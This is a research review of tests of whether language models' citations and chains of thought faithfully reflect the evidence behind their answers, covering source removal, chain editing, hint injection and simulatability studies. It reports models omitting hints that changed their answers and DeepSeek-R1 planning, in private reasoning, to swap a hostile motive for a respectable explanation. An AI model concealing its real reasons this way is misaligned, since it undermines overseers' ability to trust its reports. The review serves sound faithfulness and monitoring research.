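
Yan and colleagues tested whether a set of sources mattered by replacing it with black frames, silence or blank text of the same length. They kept the model's original response fixed and measured how much its probability fell. Their "lift" is this drop minus the drop from hiding the same number of random sources. OmniTrace's sources had a positive lift for all three models and all three kinds of input.

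For the comparison with citations, the models ran again with an instruction to cite a source after each sentence. With Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the sources that OmniTrace chose had 3.1 times as much effect as hiding the cited ones on audio and 1.7 times as much on documents. On video the two effects were equal. The effects on video were small for every method, probably because neighbouring seconds look much alike, so the test was unlikely to distinguish between the methods.

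The results differed between models. On audio, OmniTrace's sources also mattered more than the cited ones for MiniCPM-o (a lift of 0.098 against 0.064) and Qwen3-Omni (0.152 against 0.127). But the seconds of video and the document passages that MiniCPM-o cited mattered more than those OmniTrace chose. Part of the reason is that OmniTrace worked badly on documents with this model, where its sources had less than a quarter of the lift of those found by leave-one-out removal (0.105 against 0.451).

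The citations did reasonably well against random sources, which is the easier comparison to interpret. Qwen2.5-Omni's citations had a lift of 0.184 on documents, meaning that hiding them made each token about 17% less probable, on average, than hiding random passages did. The figure was about 4% on audio and about 1% on video. However, the model often failed to cite the sources that mattered most.

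These figures cover only responses that cited something valid. Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 82% of its responses about documents, 38% about audio and 31% about video. As with ContextCite, keeping the response fixed may understate a source's influence. A drop in the probability of the exact wording also doesn't mean the model would have chosen a different answer.

### When the request changes the answer

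Asking for citations can itself change a model's answers. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.3% of the video questions correctly in the ordinary run, but 55.3% when Yan and colleagues asked it for a time span after each sentence. MiniCPM-o's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.7% on audio and from 77.0% to 75.7% on video.

If asking a model to cite evidence changes its answer, the citations belong to a different response from the one it would otherwise have given. Hiding the cited seconds can then show only what the new response depends on.

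The model also seems to have copied some of its citations from the instruction, which included an example time span. Of the 120 audio responses with a time span, 32 repeated the example. A copied span might overlap the relevant part of a recording by chance, but it is very unlikely to reflect what the model used.

### Influence from sources the model does not cite

A model may also depend on sources that it doesn't cite. In one example from *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B ten retrieved documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. When the experimenters removed the documents one at a time, seven uncited documents were above the paper's threshold for influence, and one of the two cited documents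 was below it.

The example illustrates the problem but is poor evidence of how often it occurs. Faizan and Alharthi had no access to the model's probabilities, so they scored each removal by how much the wording and citations changed. A rephrased answer counts as influence even if the answer is still that both directors were American. The scores run from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.97, so no document can have scored much below 0.7. The threshold was the median score, so the "weak" cited document may have changed the output nearly as much as the others. The study also had no control to show how much a harmless edit would change the wording. It covered 7,405 questions, but the removal test was too expensive to run on all of them.

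Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, offer better evidence from a larger set of removals. They tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles, by removing each article in turn from 354 questions. In 460 cases, the removal changed the forecast probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the original articles. The experiment removed articles whether or not the model had mentioned them and compared the wording of the reasoning, so it doesn't measure how many influential articles went uncited. It shows that the reasoning can be a poor guide to which articles changed a forecast.

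### Removal tests on text in current large models

Few comparable tests of text citations exist for current large models, although the basic procedure is simple. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two versions. The model either lists the words that mattered for its prediction, which the experimenter then deletes, or rewrites the input with those words blacked out.

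Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal to improve the citations of an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama-3.1. Their reward for citing a set of sentences is:

reward = log p(statement | cited sentences alone) − log p(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

The reward is high when the cited sentences are both sufficient and necessary for the statement. The model generates up to ten sets of citations for each statement, and the system keeps the set with the highest reward. The statements stay the same, so this step moves the citations towards evidence the answer already depends on without changing what the answer depends on. The average citation score, which measures only correctness, rose from 73.8 to 77.5 on a benchmark of long documents.

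*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (Vohra, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect in a current system. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received a question and a table, and had to choose the linked Wikipedia article that would help answer the question. A later step answered the question from retrieved passages. Removing the chosen article's passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 68.8 to 85.4). Removing another passage of similar length had no reliable effect.

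This is strong evidence that the answers in these cases depended on the chosen passage, but the cases were far from typical. Vohra and colleagues picked 64 items that earlier runs got right with the passage and wrong without it. They also used only questions whose answer appeared in one linked passage and not in the table, which excludes much of the redundancy that makes other removal tests hard to interpret. The models also chose the article before answering, so these were not citations added to a finished answer.

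*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) comes closest to measuring the cite gap for text. GPT-5.6-terra and deepseek-v4-flash predicted the outcomes of clinical trials from their registered plans and quoted passages to justify the predictions. Deleting the quoted passages changed the predictions only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as deleting the same number of random passages of similar length. For comparison, hiding the cited boxes on CLEVRER flipped 2.2 times as many answers as the control.

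The low ratio may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. The two models scored 63% and 61% on predicting whether a trial would finish, where guessing would give 50%. If a model is nearly undecided, deleting almost any passage can change its prediction, which raises the effect of deleting both quoted and random passages and moves the ratio towards 1. A long trial plan may also repeat the relevant facts, so deleting a quotation may not remove the information in it. Running the same test on questions the models answer reliably, and removing every copy of the quoted fact, would better measure how much their answers depend on the evidence they quote.

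## Does the written reasoning carry the evidence to the answer?

Hiding evidence can show whether it affects the answer, but not whether it does so through the chain of thought. To test that, experimenters edit the chain and leave the evidence unchanged, or look for the answer in the model's internal state before it writes any reasoning.

### Four ways to edit a chain

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out four tests that later studies still use. It applies them to a 175-billion-parameter assistant model answering eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one algebra question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model must find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. Its chain of thought multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%.

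One test cuts the chain short and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same as with the full chain, the model didn't need the missing sentences. If it differs, the model's answer was not yet fixed at that point.

Another test inserts a mistake into the chain of thought and lets the model continue from there. When the experimenters changed the 24% in the chain to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The question still gave the correct figure, so the model was evidently relying on its chain.

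The other two tests check whether chains help for reasons other than their readable content. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the chains without seeing the questions, to test whether the original wording carried information that a human reader can't see. Accuracy stayed about the same, which makes hidden information an unlikely explanation. They also replaced the chain with a string of dots, to test whether a chain helps only by giving the model more tokens over which to compute. The dots gave no improvement over having no chain, and on some tasks longer strings made the model slightly worse. This evidence is weaker because a model may be unable to use strings of dots that look nothing like its training data. It also concerns a single model from 2023.

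The results of the first two tests varied widely by task. The last two columns of the table show the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the experimenters cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
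| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

A chain of thought can influence answers without improving them. Answers depended on the chain more on LogiQA than on any other task except AQuA, but the chain raised LogiQA accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy.

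Lanham and colleagues also removed the whole chain and measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. Very small models depended on their chains less than the 13-billion model on most tasks, probably because they couldn't reason well enough in writing to benefit. In a separate test on addition, models depended less on the chain when they were larger or the sums were easier. Models therefore seem to rely on a chain most when a question is too hard for them to answer directly but they can answer it by writing out the steps.

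### Copying a date and counting lamps

Suppose a document in the prompt states that a bridge opened in 1931, and someone asks when it opened. The model writes, "According to the document, the bridge opened in 1931, so the answer is 1931." If an experimenter deletes this chain of thought, even a model that relies entirely on the document will probably still answer 1931, because the document is still there and finding the date takes one step. The model may therefore have cited its true source in a chain it didn't need to write. To test whether the model used the document, the experimenter would have to change the date in it and see whether the answer changes.

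Suppose we ask a model how many boxes a warehouse fills if it receives 14 crates of 35 lamps, throws away 58 broken ones and packs the rest into boxes of 8. The model writes that 14 × 35 = 490, 490 − 58 = 432 and 432 ÷ 8 = 54. The question does not contain 490 or 432, so the model has to work them out.

If the model settles on 54 as soon as it has written 432, it is using the written steps as it appears to. It would be more troubling if the model were already confident of 54 before writing anything. It might have seen the same problem in training, picked up the answer from a hint or done all three calculations internally. In the last case, the written steps could still match the internal ones, but the answer wouldn't depend on them, so a reader who checked them might miss an error in the internal calculation.

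The intermediate results the model has written by the time its answer stops changing therefore matter much more than the percentage of the chain it has completed, because a model might finish the lamp calculation in three lines and spend the next twenty checking it.

### When the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located this point in three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B. They used mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain after every sentence in turn, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence in the answer it gave. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase:

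increase at sentence i = confidence after sentence i − confidence after sentence i − 1

Confidence usually increased abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's chains for one set of mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. From then on, confidence stayed high, although the models often questioned and rechecked their answers.

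Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains by up to 5 in either direction. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The early part of the chain clearly matters more. The comparison exaggerates this somewhat, because the test of the early part also removed everything after the boundary, while the test of the later part kept the early part intact. But damaging the later part changed 28% of answers, so the model still reads this text. The original version has no visible effect because it agrees with what came before. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later part as useless, since they measured only the answers the model gave when forced to stop.

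The study also can't show how often a chain was unnecessary from the start, because it excluded questions the model could already answer correctly without one. The remaining questions resemble the lamp problem more than the bridge. In many of their chains, the model made confident wrong guesses and later revised them. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which mainly uses mathematics problems, similarly reports that models that end up with a wrong answer are rarely locked into it at the beginning.

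Results differ on recall questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations as it reasoned, and had a separate model, the judge, read the chain so far and decide whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU, where most questions ask for a known fact, the probes could predict the answer almost from the beginning, long before the judge could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the probes and the judge improved at more similar rates. The difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

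Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. The choice of questions helps reconcile these results. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that a model could answer without a chain of thought, which removed most of the easy recall questions, where Boppana and colleagues found the largest effect.

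### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) looked for the answer in the activations of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, before it had written any reasoning. They used two "lenses", which translate the activations at one token and layer into words. The logit lens shows what the model would write if it stopped at that layer, and the J-lens also accounts for the average effect of the later layers.

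One question asks for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34. The table shows how often this happened on questions the model answered correctly. As a control, Zahedi and colleagues looked for a plausible wrong answer.

| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable with logit lens | Readable with J-lens | Wrong answer readable |
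|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The one-fact questions resemble the bridge question, except that the model took the facts from memory instead of a document. In the ordering puzzles, the answer appeared only once the model was writing its final steps, which is what we would hope to see with the lamps. In roughly half of the cases in the two rows between these, the model already had the answer available when it seemed to be working through several steps.

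Another experiment in the same paper illustrates that a model can have an answer available without using it. When the model was asked directly for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" was readable both at the word "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. Replacing the state with another at the city's name produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same replacement at the last word did so in at most 8%. Zahedi and colleagues made no such edits to the answers readable before a chain, so the model may have worked out "Canberra" early and then reached it again through the written steps.

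Some models do need the written steps. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on facts about invented entities and on questions that combined those facts. They then asked the models to combine facts about entities that had appeared in the training facts but not in the training questions. When a question required following a sequence of links from one entity to the next, models trained to write the intermediate entities always answered correctly, while models trained to answer directly got none right.

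Even so, correct steps didn't guarantee a correct answer. On a harder task, finding the one entity that met several conditions, the written steps were right 84% to 93% of the time, but the final answers were right only 1% to 7% of the time. Early in training, the model also gave correct answers after skipping or contradicting steps.

### Which steps draw on the input

Most of these tests treat the answer as the only outcome. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also measure how each step depends on the input and on earlier steps. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence of the input or the chain at a time and recomputes the probability of everything that follows. In its standard form, the score amounts to:

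influence of sentence j on step t = log-probability of step t with j present − log-probability of step t with j removed

The log-probabilities are averaged per token so that long and short steps are comparable. In the lamp problem, removing "490 − 58 = 432" should make "432 ÷ 8 = 54" much less likely. Removing the number of crates should have less effect at this step because the model has already used that number.

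Wei and colleagues applied the method to four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The input strongly influenced the first steps, then had gradually less influence on the next ones. Its influence later rose again, usually peaking between 50% and 80% of the way through the chain, and the peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer, but they haven't yet tested this. If they are right, evidence enters the chain at several points, and a late step may depend on the source directly as well as through earlier steps.

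Like other methods that remove one thing at a time, AttriCoT can give a low score to both copies of a repeated fact. Like ContextCite, it also assumes that influences add up, and it scores the exact wording rather than the answer.

AttriCoT predicted the effect of removing the highest-ranked sentences better than the alternatives on nearly every comparison, partly because the evaluation, like AttriCoT, worked by removing sentences. The models did badly when asked to do the ranking themselves. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's rankings scored 231 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while the model's own rankings scored at most 107.

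### When an edit changes nothing

A model may have used its chain even if changing the chain doesn't change the answer. Some measures are based on the opposite assumption. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one that replaces the whole chain with three dots and classes the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

This measure can err in both directions. In the bridge question, the model could answer without the chain, but it may still have copied the date from its own sentence in the original run. Conversely, if the dots confuse the model and its answer changes, that change counts as evidence of faithfulness.

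Inserting a mistake has a different weakness, which is that the model may correct it. If someone changes 432 to 440 in the lamp calculation, a model that relies on the chain should answer 55. A model that still answers 54 may not have used the chain, or it may have detected the error and recalculated from the question. Correcting a mistake doesn't show that the model would not have used a correct chain.

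*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this depends on the task. The researchers had 12 open models write an intermediate result that determines the answer by a fixed rule, then edited that result and asked for a new answer. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric as true or false and adds up the score. In another, it traces the variables of a short program and predicts the output.

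For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the score matched the rubric 83% of the time both before and after the edits. On the programs, the output matched the trace 74% of the time before the edits and only 17% afterwards. The original program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output without the edited trace. The models could not reliably score a student's answer without a rubric, averaging only 27% accuracy.

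But error recovery can't be the whole explanation. Some edits introduced a mistake into a correct result, and others corrected a wrong one. Models generally followed the corrections less, though they should have followed them more if they ignored edits mainly because they spotted mistakes. Part of the reason may be that corrections were possible only where the model had already made a mistake, probably on harder questions.

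An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the text that was edited. The evidence that it didn't use the chain of thought is stronger when the answer was settled before any reasoning and also stays the same after several believable edits to intermediate results.

### When the answer follows the edit

The reverse inference starts from text that experimenters put into the chain. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had an item that the models nearly always included, which for the scientists was Albert Einstein. The experimenters then inserted a sentence about avoiding Einstein at the start of the model's private reasoning. One version gave a plausible reason, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name,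 and the other gave an extreme reason, hatred of humans.

| Model | Item included, no injection | Item included, plausible reason | Item included, extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

Text in the reasoning can clearly determine an answer. The experiment had no control with an irrelevant sentence, but general confusion would be unlikely to remove the one named item so reliably.

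It doesn't follow that the reasoning that models write for themselves usually does so. The injected sentence contradicted what the model would otherwise have answered, whereas a model's own chain often agrees with an answer the model could have reached without it. The injected sentence also named the item to leave out, so the model could follow it without drawing any conclusion from evidence.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises a similar concern that a model steering through a scene might copy the words "turn right" from injected reasoning without following the argument. To address this, the paper keeps the description of the scene plausible and reverses only the conclusion, but a model that copies the direction would follow the reversed conclusion too. A better test would change an earlier step and leave the model to work out the consequence.

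In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this with questions that require two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented names. The model writes the name it finds at each step. They ran a second version of the prompt in which one lookup led to a different name, and copied the activations at that name into the original run. The list contained the facts needed to continue from the new name, so they knew which final answer to expect.

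In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of these patches produced the expected answer, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were patched into a random position. Patching the fact in the prompt worked 83% of the time, so patching a written step had nearly as much effect as patching the fact behind it. This is good evidence for mediation. Each step only copied a name from the prompt, but copied steps can still matter when each lookup depends on the one before.

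The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the questions got longer. Patches worked 68.4% of the time with two lookups and 29.7% with six. Lanham and colleagues found the opposite for addition, where models depended more on their chains when problems were harder. The small model may be losing track of long sequences. Only 120 of its 250 runs were usable.

Simply replacing the name in the text worked 88.2% of the time in Qwen3-4B. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much answers depend on the steps. They may be partly right, but patching could also understate that dependence. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, and even patching the fact in the prompt had less effect than the text edit.

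Both methods also share a limitation with planting false facts in passages, because they create a conflict that is absent from an ordinary run.

### Asking the models what changed their answers

Hao and colleagues also asked each model why it had left out the expected item. The table shows how often each model presented the injected reason as its own.

| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
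|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Otherwise, the models often gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Another model classified the explanations and agreed with the majority of human judges in 93.6% of a sample of 500.

These rates probably overstate how often models hide the reason without being told to. In the conversations the paper prints in full, the system prompt tells the model that its reasoning is private and that users can't see it without permission, so a model that doesn't disclose its reasoning may be following that instruction. The number of follow-up questions also equals the number of injections, so the rates seem to include cases where the model still listed the item and had nothing to explain.

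The difference between the two columns is harder to dismiss. Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason in most cases and the extreme one in fewer than a fifth, so it could apparently report the text but often didn't when the reason was offensive. In one of DeepSeek-R1's conversations, the private reasoning referred back to the hostile motive and included a plan to replace it with a respectable explanation, so someone who read only the explanation wouldn't have learned why Einstein was missing.

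## Is an explanation that leaves things out still faithful?

When experimenters tampered with models' reasoning to keep Einstein off a list, the models often didn't mention the tampering in their explanations. Some researchers call an explanation unfaithful if it omits something that changed the answer. Others reply that any explanation in words leaves out most of the computation, so an incomplete explanation can still report part of it accurately. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which experimenters introduce an influence on the answer themselves and check whether the model mentions it.

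### Slipping a hint into the prompt

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A. The experimenters ask again, but this time the prompt begins "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model still answers A, the case doesn't count. If it switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. The usual result is a rate:

unfaithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

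The hint is text in the input that affects the answer, so the test checks whether a model discloses evidence that it used. In ordinary use, nobody knows for certain what a complete explanation should contain, but in this test the experimenters know at least one thing it should include.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested models with hints and argued that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues consider chains of thought valuable for monitoring models but warn against relying on them alone.

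*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply by Zaman and Srivastava from December 2025, first repeats the test on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B with three hints. The first hint is the professor's opinion, and the second gives the answer in a block of XML metadata. The third marks the right option with black squares in some solved examples, then marks the hinted option the same way in the real question. For every model, question set and hint, the chain didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the switched answers. With the metadata and the squares, almost none of the chains mentioned it. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, also left the hint out of most chains, with a lowest rate of 65%.

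These rates depend on the model gpt-oss-20b, which judged whether each chain mentioned the hint. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but always answering "no" would also match most of the labels. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. If all these figures come from one sample, about 16% of the chains mentioned the hint and the judge counted about 14%. The overall rate would then be roughly right, even though the judge often picked the wrong chains.

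A model can also switch to the hinted option by chance, since any added text may disturb its answer. In that case, the hint's suggestion would not have influenced the answer, so there would be no such influence for the chain of thought to mention. A matched control would be to add a sentence of similar length that favours no option and count how often the model switches to the hinted option.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

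Zaman and Srivastava accept that models leave hints out of their chains of thought, but deny that this makes the chains unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many components, and a chain of thought has to compress that into a linear account. They think the hint test is useful for measuring what models report, but not whether the reported reasoning matches the computation.

To support this, they ran two other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. A chain passes the three-dots test if the answer changes. More than 20% of the chains passed in many settings, and 60% passed for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. The other test retrains the model to forget one step of the chain, then asks the question again without a chain. The chain passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way passed.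 Gemma did worse on this test and better on the three-dots test.

The tests disagree in these results, but that doesn't count against the hint test, because the other two measure something else. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for C, and the model then relies on that argument. Replacing the argument with dots changes the answer, so the chain passes that test. But someone who reads the chain still doesn't learn that the professor's opinion led the model to write the argument.

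Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 chains per question, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and calculated the probability that at least one of k such chains mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor hint, Gemma's score was close to 0.9 for 16 chains, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other hints, the scores of these small models barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, and that we would not expect the steady rise if models were faithful only occasionally.

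I don't find this convincing. The score rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If a model had a 10% chance of mentioning it in each chain, it would have about an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A flat line may mean only that the model almost never mentions that kind of hint. The experiment also gave the models more attempts rather than more room in each, so it doesn't test whether they left out the hint for lack of space. Users also normally see only one chain rather than the best of 16.

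### Tracing the hint through the chain

The paper's better argument uses causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the chain of thought and how much bypasses it. The professor's opinion could directly change which option the model picks, or it could change the reasoning the model writes, which then changes the answer.

To separate these routes, Zaman and Srivastava mixed prompts and chains from different runs. They had the model write one chain without the hint and one with it, and kept cases where the second chain never mentions the hint. They then paired each chain with both versions of the prompt and recorded the probability of the hinted answer. The numbers below are invented.

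| Prompt | Chain | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |
| With the hint | Written with the hint | 0.80 |

The direct effect is the change from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original chain:

direct effect = p(C | hint, original chain) − p(C | no hint, original chain) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

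The indirect effect is the change from swapping in the other chain while keeping the hint out of the prompt:

indirect effect = p(C | no hint, hinted chain) − p(C | no hint, original chain) = 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35

The two effects needn't add up to the total effect, which is 0.70 here. The remaining 0.15 appears only when the hint and the new chain are both present. The real analysis averages each effect over many questions.

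With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, but its size relative to the direct effect varied. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two of the sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The metadata hint acted mostly directly, and the black squares hint acted mostly through the chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata gives the answer away, which encourages the model to justify it afterwards, while with the squares the model relies more on the chain to reach the answer.

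The larger models gave mixed results. Llama-3.3-70B showed an indirect effect on both question sets tested, and Qwen3-32B showed one on StrategyQA with the professor hint. With the metadata hint, however, the chains Qwen wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the indirect effect was negative.

This is good evidence that many chains that omit a hint still affect the answer, but weaker evidence that they give the real reasons for it. A model might settle on C because of the professor, write an argument for C, and then base its answer on that argument. The indirect effect would be large even though the argument began as a rationalization. If the chain states its conclusion, the model may also copy the letter C. Deleting the conclusion and checking whether the rest of the argument still favours C would help to distinguish these cases.

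Zaman and Srivastava also used the logit lens to look for traces of the hint inside the models when the chains contained no hint words. Words such as "professor" sometimes ranked among the top five candidates, often near the word "answer", after "however" or at the start of a numbered step. This suggests that the hint remained active while the model was writing, but the lens can't show that the hint influenced those steps.

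Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to disclose every critical cause of the answer. A hint that flips the answer is surely critical, so a chain that omits it is unfaithful. On a narrower definition, a chain is faithful if the steps it includes influenced the answer, and some chains that omit the hint would qualify.

I think the omission matters under either definition to someone deciding whether to trust the evidence a model highlights. If a chain of thought quotes a passage in support of C but leaves out the professor's opinion, a reader would expect the model to answer C without that opinion too. The reader would be wrong, even if the passage had some influence. One way to measure how much an omission matters is to test whether it leads readers to predict the model's behaviour incorrectly.

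### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model might receive a short profile of a patient, predict whether the patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then receives the profile of a similar patient and predicts the first model's answer for that patient. It does this once with the explanation and once without, and both times it has the original profile and answer. If the two patients differ only in age, an explanation that mentions the influence of age should help the predictor.

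The score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right about 700 of 1,000 new cases without explanations and 790 with them. Accuracy rises by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

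Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. Five models served as predictors, including some of the 18, such as Qwen3-32B. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Taking both cases from the datasets avoids the unnatural inputs that deleting words can create.

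Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The gain increased with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. It varied a lot by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question, so Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. The actual gain was 35.6% out of a possible 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, and 34.9% out of a possible 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B.

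Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed the principle of not intervening. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

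The explanation gave a general rule and didn't mention gender, which seems to have determined the answer. Each model answered each case only once, so this pair could be due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Across the datasets, misleading explanations weren't usually about protected characteristics. In income prediction, for example, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race.

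The explanations were free text about short profiles, most of which list about ten features. The models didn't quote evidence from a document, so the predictors never had to judge whether a quoted sentence mattered. The results show that explanations can carry information about a model's decisions, but not how well a highlighted passage would convey it.

### Explanations from another model

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used only the three strongest models in each family.

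| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another family's | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations did better in every model family, and every difference was statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models had an advantage even though they don't write out reasoning before answering. In models that do, part of the advantage could come from that reasoning, which an outsider doesn't see.

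I find it more striking that the outsiders' explanations produced roughly 90% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on access to the model that made the decision. An explanation may help mainly by stating which features a sensible model would consider.

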